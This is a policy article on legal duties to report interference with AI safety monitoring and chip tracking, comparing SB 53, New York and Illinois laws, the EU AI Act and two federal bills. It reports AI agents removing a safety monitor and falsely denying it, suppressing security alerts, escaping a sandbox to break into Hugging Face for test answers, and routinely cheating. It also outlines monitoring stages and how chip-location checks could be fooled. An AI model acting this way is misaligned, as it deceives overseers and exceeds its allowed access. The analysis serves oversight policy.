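# Duties to report interference with AI oversight and compute monitoring

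## What is monitored and what a duty to report consists of

A duty to report interference with AI oversight is a legal obligation to tell an authority when a person, organisation, state or AI model has disabled, deceived or got around the checks on advanced AI. One type of check is safety monitoring, in which AI developers watch their own models' outputs, actions and logs for dangerous or disobedient behaviour. The other is compute monitoring, in which chip makers, cloud companies, governments and (under some proposals) international inspectors track where AI chips are, who uses them and for what. "Compute" means computing power. Several US states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report certain incidents. US lawmakers have also drawn up tracking rules for exported chips. Arms control inspectors have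 relied on seals and cameras for decades.

A duty to report is of interest because outsiders can rarely see evidence of interference. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products, which rarely contain the detail an outsider would need. If a monitor stops working inside a developer's network or in a locked data hall, a regulator usually cannot tell, and the people who do notice may have reasons to keep quiet.

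### Safety monitoring

Frontier models increasingly work as agents that read files, write and run code and operate other software, often for long stretches with no person watching. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* sets out the stages of the monitoring that OpenAI described in October 2026 for its own agents. First, small classifiers called activation probes scan the numerical activity inside the model for suspicious patterns. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms as a result, and also passes on a random 5% of the activity they did not flag. A separate AI model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised action. If it flags something, an investigative agent goes through the available transcripts, reconstructs the order of events and can run code in an isolated environment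 to check the evidence. Internal coding work and the most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer.

Human responders step in when this monitoring finds something that may need intervention. How quickly that can happen matters for any legal deadline. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two cases. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of a July incident in which its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.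 The replay was a fairly easy test, because the incident was already known and OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards after it. Still, it suggests that a developer can learn of a problem a day or more before anyone outside the company is harmed.

Logs and access controls supplement the monitors. Logs are the raw record of what an agent did, and investigators need to be able to trust them. OpenAI therefore recommends write-once storage, which nobody can edit, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Access controls limit what a model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxes (closed environments with restricted privileges), virtual machines that separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. These controls are distinct from monitoring, which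 matters below because a model can breach one while a working monitor records it.

Automated alarms don't catch everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. The analysis covered production incidents of all kinds, so it isn't direct evidence about interference. But it is a reason to expect that a technician or engineer will sometimes be the one to discover interference, and to write the duty to report with that person in mind.

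### Compute monitoring

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which can be counted and located. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check where they are. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and set up security cameras to confirm that none leave. Alternatively, a chip, perhaps with the help of a small processor beside it, can prove its location remotely by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that comes back within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres from the server. Inspections could begin at once, given access, but remote location checks need chips with better protection against tampering, which is interference with the monitoring device or its data.

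Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. One method in Scher and Thiergart's survey is compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of the work its chips have done, and a verifier checks the entries, for instance by re-running a sample of the declared work. The operator then tries to show that too few unverified chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain for a forbidden training run. Every hour that a monitoring device is off adds to the unverified total.

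Compute providers, the firms that rent out computing power, already hold a good deal of information about their customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing records and basic technical data probably let a provider work out how much computation a customer has used and whether the customer was training a large model or just running a finished one. Identity checks would tie the account to a real company. The provider can't see what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless the customer shares its code and data.

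### Interference and its possible authors

Interference means any deliberate act, by a person, organisation, state or AI model, that disables, deceives or gets around safety or compute monitoring.

The best documented case is interference by a model itself. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* that on 6 October 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying code and afterwards wrongly denied it. Three days earlier, another agent had suppressed automatic security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send messages on the office chat system as covering them too.

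The remaining sources of interference are human, and the examples here are invented. An insider might be an engineer who switches off logging on a project that would fail review. A customer might rent chips in another firm's name, so that the provider's records name the wrong company. An outside attacker might erase the traces of a break-in from a developer's logs. A state might sign an agreement to limit training runs and then give inspectors a false register of its chips. Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced states as the main threat to international verification, though they are discussing future agreements, not an actual case.

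"Deliberate" seems to fit the two OpenAI agents because, by OpenAI's account, both had considered whether to keep the safeguards and then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The word has to mean that a person or model chose an act knowing that it affected the monitoring. If it required malice, nobody could apply it to a model, and an engineer could avoid it by citing a deadline.

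A fault differs from interference because nobody chooses it. In the September incident, the configuration error was a fault. The model then deliberately used the error to reach the internet, which was an act against containment, but the monitoring kept working and detected it. On the facts reported, there was therefore no interference with monitoring. A law about security incidents in general should cover that event, but a law about interference with monitoring might well not.

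Authorised tests look like interference from the outside. With Anthropic's cooperation, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities (METR, 2026). This differed from a real attack because Anthropic had permitted it. California's law makes a similar allowance by excluding deception by a model in an evaluation set up to provoke it. An exemption for tests must be limited to what was authorised. The models that attacked Hugging Face were under test at the time, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, but whatever OpenAI had authorised them to do inside the test, it had not authorised an attack on another company.

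Ordinary misuse is in principle the easiest to tell apart from interference. A criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud misuses the model but leaves the checks intact, and the monitoring may catch the misuse. Brundage and colleagues likewise list intentional misuse separately from unintended model behaviour and from failures of information security. The boundary is less clear for users who word a request so that a filter lets it through. They do get around a check, in a small way, but a popular service has too many of them to report one by one, so the duty needs some threshold of seriousness that excludes them.

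### What sets a duty to report apart

A duty to monitor, rather than a duty to report, determines how hard anyone must look. Sidhu and colleagues treat monitoring and reporting as separate stages, each with its own gaps. Heim and colleagues make the same distinction for compute providers, separating record-keeping and customer verification from passing information to the authorities. Both duties are needed, because a firm that only has to report what it finds can stay within the law by looking less, and one that only has to monitor can keep its findings to itself.

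A duty to report interference applies to whoever discovers it, whereas a duty not to interfere applies to whoever might cause it. Someone who had no part in the interference can therefore breach the duty to report by staying silent. Most of the legal difficulty arises when the firm that discovers the interference also caused it, because the duty then requires the firm to report itself.

Some reporting is permitted but not required. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting systems in other fields typically require businesses to report and let users and the public do so voluntarily. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a voluntary channel for AI that accepts reports of all kinds of flaws, hazards and incidents, and keeps the required questions few so as not to discourage people. Permission to report can bring in information that no company would disclose on its own, but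 it gives people who would prefer to stay silent no reason to report.

### The eight parts of a duty, in one case

Suppose a compute provider rents out AI chips. A regulator has installed a device on one row of 1,000 chips, which records how heavily the chips are used and sends in the readings. On Monday at 08:00, a technician finds the device unplugged. Its last reading dates from Friday at 22:00, and the maintenance log has no entry for the row. The device has been off for 58 hours, so up to 58,000 chip-hours have gone unverified. Somebody may have unplugged it to hide a training run, or a cleaner may have caught the cable with a trolley.

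The **duty-holder** is the person, firm or state that the law requires to report. The technician found the device, but a sensible law would probably place the duty on the provider, which has lawyers, records and the power to investigate, and require her only to tell her manager. The customer renting the row might have to report too. If each of them can assume that another will report, the law has to specify who must report first.

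The **trigger** is the event that brings the duty into force. One possible trigger is "the device stopped reporting and no logged work explains it", which the technician can check on the spot. If the trigger were instead "someone interfered with the device", the provider would have to reach that conclusion first, and might go weeks without doing so. A trigger tied to harm would not cover an unplugged device, because nobody has been injured. Sidhu and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of trigger. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, while California's definition covers some acts of deception by a model before any harm occurs.

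**Standard of knowledge.** The law may require a report only when the duty-holder is certain of interference, when it has reasonable grounds to believe interference occurred, or when it merely suspects it. The law may also count what a firm should have known. On Monday morning, the provider is certain that the device is off but can only guess why. It also matters whose knowledge counts. If a night guard saw the dead indicator light on Saturday and thought nothing of it, the provider may have "known" for two days without any manager having heard.

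The **reporting clock** is the time allowed between the trigger and the report. If the clock is 72 hours, the deadline depends on when it starts. Counted from the last reading, the deadline falls on Monday at 22:00, fourteen hours after the discovery. Counted from the discovery, it falls on Thursday at 08:00. If the clock starts only when an internal inquiry decides on Wednesday at noon that interference is likely, the provider has until Saturday at noon, and a slower inquiry would give it more time. The periods in the Californian and European laws that Sidhu and colleagues compare range from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the law and the severity of the event.

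The provider would most obviously report interference to the regulator that owns the device. Police may also need to know if there are signs of a break-in. Telling the customer is riskier, since the customer may be the one who disconnected it. If the device was installed under an agreement between states, the provider would presumably tell its own government, which would then have to decide what obligations it had to the other side.

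A first report could be short, with a fuller one to follow. It could list the device affected, its last good reading, the time of discovery, who had access to the hall, how many chip-hours are unaccounted for, what footage the provider has saved, and what the provider doesn't yet know. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with incident reports on AI agents, recommends avoiding free narrative and using categories coarse enough that no entry identifies anyone. That suits a database shared across an industry but would be of little use to an inspector who has to find one particular cable, so the same event may call for a detailed confidential report and a vaguer public one.

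**Protection for the reporter.** The technician needs protection from losing her job if her employer would rather she had said nothing. The provider may ask for use protection, a rule that bars the authorities from using its report as evidence or grounds for enforcement against it. Without such a rule, a provider that suspects its own night shift has a motive to stay silent. Civil aviation has long dealt with this problem. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to an EU regulation that combines mandatory reporting of aviation incidents with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a confidential US reporting system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator.

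**Penalty.** The law has to penalize failing to report, reporting late and reporting falsely, separately from any punishment for the interference itself. California's law allows penalties of up to a million dollars per violation against large developers. In the data hall, a provider that reports on time and finds that a careless cleaner unplugged the device should pay no penalty. A provider that plugs the device back in and doesn't report it has broken the duty even if the cleaner was to blame, and a fine smaller than the rent on the row would probably not deter it.

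## Developers' duties when a model subverts monitoring

The closest thing in American law to a duty to report interference is a single clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of these incidents, but their laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027.

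SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require that harm has already happened. These three are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and the occurrence of a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines by mass casualties or enormous damage. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, occurs when a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. An event must meet all of these conditions, and several of them are hard to apply.

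### The deception clause, part by part

The clause covers only the conduct of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and not the conduct of people. A developer need not report an engineer who switches off logging on a risky project. It also need not report an intruder who disables the monitoring, unless the intruder also gains access to the model's weights and somebody is hurt.

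SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques". Presumably the model has to lead its developer to believe something false, or at least hide something. A model that deletes a monitor and leaves the deletion visible in the logs hasn't obviously done either. The OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor on 6 October 2026 and then denied it is a difficult case. The denial was false, but it may have been a simple error. It also came after the monitor was gone, and the clause requires deception to be the means of subverting the monitoring. California's attorney general could answer that the denial kept the monitoring down for longer, because nobody restores a monitor they think is still running.

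The clause probably wouldn't apply to the other OpenAI agent, which suppressed security alerts. That agent disabled part of the monitoring, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it misled anyone.

The clause also applies only if the model deceives its own developer and the controls or monitoring are that developer's. Suppose a bank rents a frontier model to write software, and the model hides changes to the bank's logging from the bank's staff. This is a serious problem for the bank, but the developer may never hear of it, and the clause wouldn't require the developer to report it if it did. The clause also doesn't cover a model that tampers with a regulator's device on a row of chips.

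"Controls or monitoring" covers sandboxes and network barriers as well as monitors, so a model that uses deception to escape a closed environment can meet this part of the test even if every monitor works. It is less clear whether a failed attempt counts. If a monitor catches a model trying to deceive it, the model has arguably not subverted anything, but the developer learns about as much as it would have from a successful attempt.

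The exemption for evaluations spares developers from reporting their own experiments, but only those "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. A test of coding or hacking skill doesn't qualify just because it is a test. However, the developer decides what its tests are for, and unless it wrote down a test's purpose beforehand, it can later describe that purpose broadly enough to claim the exemption.

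Most events probably fail to meet the remaining condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight; or evasion of control by its developer or user. A model that subverts its developer's controls is already close to evading control, so it will often meet the conduct requirement. The scale requirement is harder to meet, because someone at the company has to connect an event such as a coding agent's removal of one monitor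 to a risk of harm that large.

It is also unclear what baseline the increase in risk should be measured against, because SB 53 does not provide one. If the baseline is the developer's own earlier assessment, a firm that already rated its model as very dangerous could treat a new deception as confirming that assessment and not report it. A firm that had rated the same model as less dangerous would have to report the same event. The legislature can't have wanted to excuse a firm from reporting because it had judged its model to be more dangerous.

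### Clocks, recipients and penalties in three states

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She has since signed those changes, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which replace most of the original text with language close to that of California's law. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

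The three laws differ most in their reporting deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours and requires the developer to report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Illinois also allows 72 hours but requires the developer to tell both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell the appropriate authority for the emergency, such as the police.

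The deadlines also run from different events. In New York, the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses reasonable belief alone. Suppose that on 3 March an engineer notices a missing monitor. On 5 March the company learns enough from the logs to form a reasonable belief that a model removed it by deception and that the other parts of the definition are met, and on 15 March an internal inquiry confirms this. The report is due on 8 March in New York and Illinois. California's statute doesn't settle whether "discovering" means noticing that something is wrong, which would make the report due on 18 March, or reaching a conclusion, which would make it due on 30 March.

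Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states. If that is right, developers will in practice follow the 72-hour deadline instead of California's 15-day one from January 2027, because a company that has already reported to New York and Illinois gains little by delaying its report to California.

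The report can contain very little detail. A developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and also indicates on the states' forms whether the model was in internal use. Giving the reasons is uncomfortable, because the company has to assert in writing that its own model deceived it and thereby showed a greater risk of catastrophe. But the developer doesn't have to hand over logs or explain how the model defeated the monitor, and a follow-up report is optional in all three states. New York's office can write rules to request more, including information from after an incident. California's Department of Technology annually reviews only the definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

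A large frontier developer must also send California a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another schedule it proposes. The safety framework that it must publish and follow has to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight. The state could therefore still learn of interference that falls outside the deception clause, though perhaps months later and in a sentence or two.

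All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government after considering trade secrets and security. The public gets a yearly summary with the names removed. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's in 2029.

This makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether anyone has reported anything. California has a working portal, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers and members of the public can file in confidence. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists the January 2027 deadline but no summary yet. If the first summary shows no reports, that won't establish that no model subverted monitoring in 2026, since developers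 may have decided that the definition didn't cover real events.

California caps the penalty for a violation by a large developer at $1 million. New York and Illinois set the same cap for a first violation but raise it to $3 million for later ones. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model with investors' money has the same duty to report, but the penalty provisions don't apply to it.

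### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the models in a sandbox without internet access. As Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful unreleased model found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

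Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this event, even though it looks like the kind that legislators wrote incident reporting laws to cover. They examine the wording that all three states' laws share, although only California's was in force in July.

Nobody died or was injured, so the three kinds of incident that require harm don't apply. It is less clear whether the deception clause does. The agents got around their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that the public accounts available in July didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. If deception depends on intention or concealment, the developer needs evidence about both before it knows whether it must report.

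They think the evaluation exemption probably doesn't help OpenAI. The test was meant to bring out hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, and as far as they know, its designers had not contemplated an attack on a real company. They say only that this part of the clause is "arguably" met.

In their view, catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy. Autonomous hacking can make a model's actions more damaging, but so can most improvements in capability. An incident with little financial loss and no injuries is also far less severe than one with mass casualties.

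They may be somewhat too pessimistic on this last point. The clause concerns risk, so the modest damage at Hugging Face doesn't settle the question. SB 53's list of dangerous conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both in one episode. A system that can find an unknown flaw, escape and break into a company unaided could plausibly do a billion dollars of damage to a different target. OpenAI could reply that it ran the test because it expected the models to be capable hackers, so the breach showed little that was new. A court might reject that argument, but a company has to decide whether to file without a ruling, and the doubts compound. If its lawyers gave each of the three contested parts an independent 60% chance of being met, they would put the chance that the event was reportable at about 22%.

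Arnold and Llerena's more basic complaint is that the clause, as currently worded, requires a developer to settle privately whether a model deceived it and whether the event points to a greater danger before any duty to report arises. Those are questions for an investigation, and the purpose of a report is to let the authorities start one.

A clear duty to report would not have produced much detail either. Arnold and Llerena's questions include how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, and whether similar incidents had happened before. The state forms do not cover any of this. A duty would have changed the timing, and perhaps who heard first. If OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face announced it, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 19 July, two days before OpenAI went public. California's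 15-day deadline would have fallen on 31 July.

### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

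Article 3 defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list doesn't include deceiving a developer or disabling a monitor. Under this definition, the behaviour of the October agents at OpenAI would have triggered a report only if it had led to one of the listed harms.

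"Without undue delay" is vague, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, replaces it with specific deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It must also describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, which is much closer to what Arnold and Llerena wanted than California's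 short statement.

The five-day category matters most for interference. Under the Code, cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit this category far better than the American deception clause, because the category doesn't require anyone to decide what the agents intended. If OpenAI had first learned of its models' involvement on 16 July, the report would have been due on 21 July.

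The Code covers cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition does not mention them. Signing the Code is voluntary and is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A company that did not report a breach could argue that the Act never required it to, since an intrusion with little lasting damage is not serious harm to property. The Commission could answer that the company accepted the Code's reading when it signed. It is also unclear whether the Act's duties cover unreleased models, since those duties apply to models placed on the European market. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released to anyone.

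The potential fines are far larger than the American ones, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the Commission to begin imposing them on these providers from August 2026. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements, so an American agency could learn from European authorities about an incident that no American law required the company to report.

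### Two federal bills

Two bills introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026 would create a federal duty, and they address the problems with California's wording differently. The broader one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the co-sponsors. The terms described below are from the bill as introduced.

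The FRONTIER Act keeps the four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or loss of control of the model would be reportable. The deception clause, including its catastrophic risk requirement, stays practically unchanged. A developer would have to report an incident to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it had occurred. If death or serious injury were imminent, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

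Without the harm requirement, "loss of control" would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, since agents that leave a sandbox and attack a company nobody told them to attack are out of control in the ordinary sense. But the bill doesn't define the phrase, and Arnold and Llerena warn that it is as hard to define as deception and arguably doesn't fit the breach. A developer could argue that it never lost control of the model because it could have shut the agents down at any time and had only failed to notice what they were doing. That argument is even easier to make about the October monitor removal, where the agent continued its coding work and OpenAI could stop it at any time.

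The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is much shorter and goes further. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). It would require developers to report behaviour that expresses a model's attempt to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, circumvent safeguards, resist being shut down or modified, or gain unauthorised access. The duty would cover unsuccessful attempts, and developers would not have to show any connection with catastrophe.

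Moran's exemption for evaluations is also tighter. A developer could decline to report only if the test alone had produced the behaviour, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour did not indicate what the model would do in deployment. A company that deliberately provoked a model into sabotaging a monitor would therefore have to report the result if it concluded that the model would do the same when customers used it.

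The bill also covers near misses, in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or an outsider's action prevented it. If Hugging Face's security staff had stopped the agents at the last moment, and OpenAI's safeguards had played no part, OpenAI might have had to report that too.

The developer would have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. The Secretary of Commerce could shorten this period and would have to set a shorter one for imminent or continuing risks of serious harm. The report would have to include any known safeguard failure and the date the developer found out, and the developer would have to supplement it as it learned more. The Secretary could also demand records and issue subpoenas, which would help when a first report is vague. In return, the bill would give developers a form of use protection.

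| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Trigger most relevant to interference | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports |
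| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Starts 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports |
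| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; Code voluntary | Serious harm; under the Code, also a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Bill | Loss of control or access to weights, even without harm; California's deception clause | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | Commerce Department; law enforcement for 24-hour reports |
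| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | An attempt to evade oversight, deceive operators or circumvent safeguards; some near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; faster if serious harm is imminent or continuing | Secretary of Commerce |

Moran's bill is the only one of these texts that would fairly clearly cover the agent that removed OpenAI's monitor. That agent circumvented a safeguard, so nobody would need to work out whether its false denial came too late to count. It is still doubtful whether the bill would cover the agent that silenced the alerts. That agent believed, or at least reasoned, that it was following an instruction, which is hard to describe as an attempt to evade oversight. The bill's catch-all for behaviour that undermines people's ability to control a model reliably might still cover it.

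METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, in a passage that Arnold and Llerena quote, and a developer running huge numbers of agents will constantly see small attempts to get around safeguards. Read literally, Moran's bill is broad enough to require the developer to report a great many of these attempts to the Commerce Department. The bill directs the Secretary to avoid undue burden and to describe clearly what developers must report, so the amount of reporting would depend heavily on the regulations. The duty would not start until the Secretary had designated the models and developers it covers, which the bill allows 180 days to do.

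Both bills would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a developer that failed to report for 30 days could face penalties of up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and up to $60 million under Moran's bill. The FRONTIER Act's penalty would apply to every frontier developer, which would close the gap that the state laws leave for companies with little revenue.

Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so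 a Republican sponsor would depend on allies such as Trahan to revive the proposal. Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal legislation would take over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If a federal law replaced them with the July text, developers would keep the 72-hour deadline and gain a duty to report loss of control even when it caused no harm, but the deception clause and its difficulties would remain.

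These reporting duties largely leave out interference by people. The FRONTIER Act would require a report when anyone, human or machine, gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and Moran's bill would cover credible attempts to steal them. Neither provision would cover an engineer who quietly turns off the logging on a training run. Moran's bill would let the Secretary add that case by regulation. Under the others, a company that discovered what the engineer had done and restored the logs would have no duty to report it, so long as no listed harm or loss of control followed.

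## Duties of chip exporters and cloud providers

A developer's duty to report covers, at most, what its own models do, so it doesn't cover a customer who disguises a training run on rented chips or a smuggler who fools the tracking software on a shipment. Chip sellers and cloud providers are the companies most likely to notice these acts. Since May 2025, Congress has been working on a bill that could require sellers to report tampering. Proposals covering cloud providers are older but have made less progress.

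### Proving where a chip is

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Smugglers evade the restrictions by diversion, in which a buyer in a permitted country receives the chips and sends them on to a restricted one. Exporters usually can't see this happen because they lose track of the chips after delivery.

Location checking, which times a chip's replies to a server in a known place, extends that view. The server, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip combines the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The server checks the result and notes how long it took to arrive. The number is new each time, so nobody can record an old answer and replay it, and the key belongs to one chip, so a different chip can't answer in its place. The speed of light then sets a ceiling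 on the distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Singapore, and the chip replies to a landmark server there in 4 milliseconds. The signal had to go there and back, so the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip isn't in China. If someone had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would have taken at least 17 milliseconds. In practice it would take 26 or more, because light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables don't run straight.

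The check can confirm that a chip is near the server, but it can't prove that a chip has been moved. If network congestion makes a chip that never left Singapore take 40 milliseconds to answer, its maximum possible distance from the server rises to 6,000 kilometres. That range includes nearly all of China, so the result isn't useful. Each millisecond the chip spends computing its answer also adds 150 kilometres, unless the verifier is confident enough of the processing time to subtract it.

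The key is the weak point. Relaying the signal from Shenzhen through a computer in Singapore doesn't help a smuggler, since the relay only adds delay. But a smuggler who extracted the key could leave it in a cheap computer in Singapore and send the chip anywhere, and the server would keep receiving prompt, correct answers. No check would fail, so someone would have to discover the interference another way, such as from a tip or by opening the server rack.

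Audits need no cryptography, only an inspector who counts the chips and ideally checks their serial numbers. The bill on chip tracking refers only to "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a data centre can move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. It could also borrow chips to make up the count. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The word "periodic" leaves the Commerce Department free to choose either predictable or surprise inspections.

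The remaining option is attestation, in which a company periodically declares that all its chips are accounted for. This is cheap and suits an American cloud company that runs its own buildings abroad. However, it relies on the company to report missing chips when the company has the most to lose from doing so. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version of the bill dated 28 June 2026, tries to limit this risk. It accepts attestations only from American-headquartered companies, their subsidiaries and others that the Secretary of Commerce finds reliable. The American companies must also verifiably certify that they keep continuous and secure control of the chips until disposal, including during repair.

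### The tampering clause and its versions

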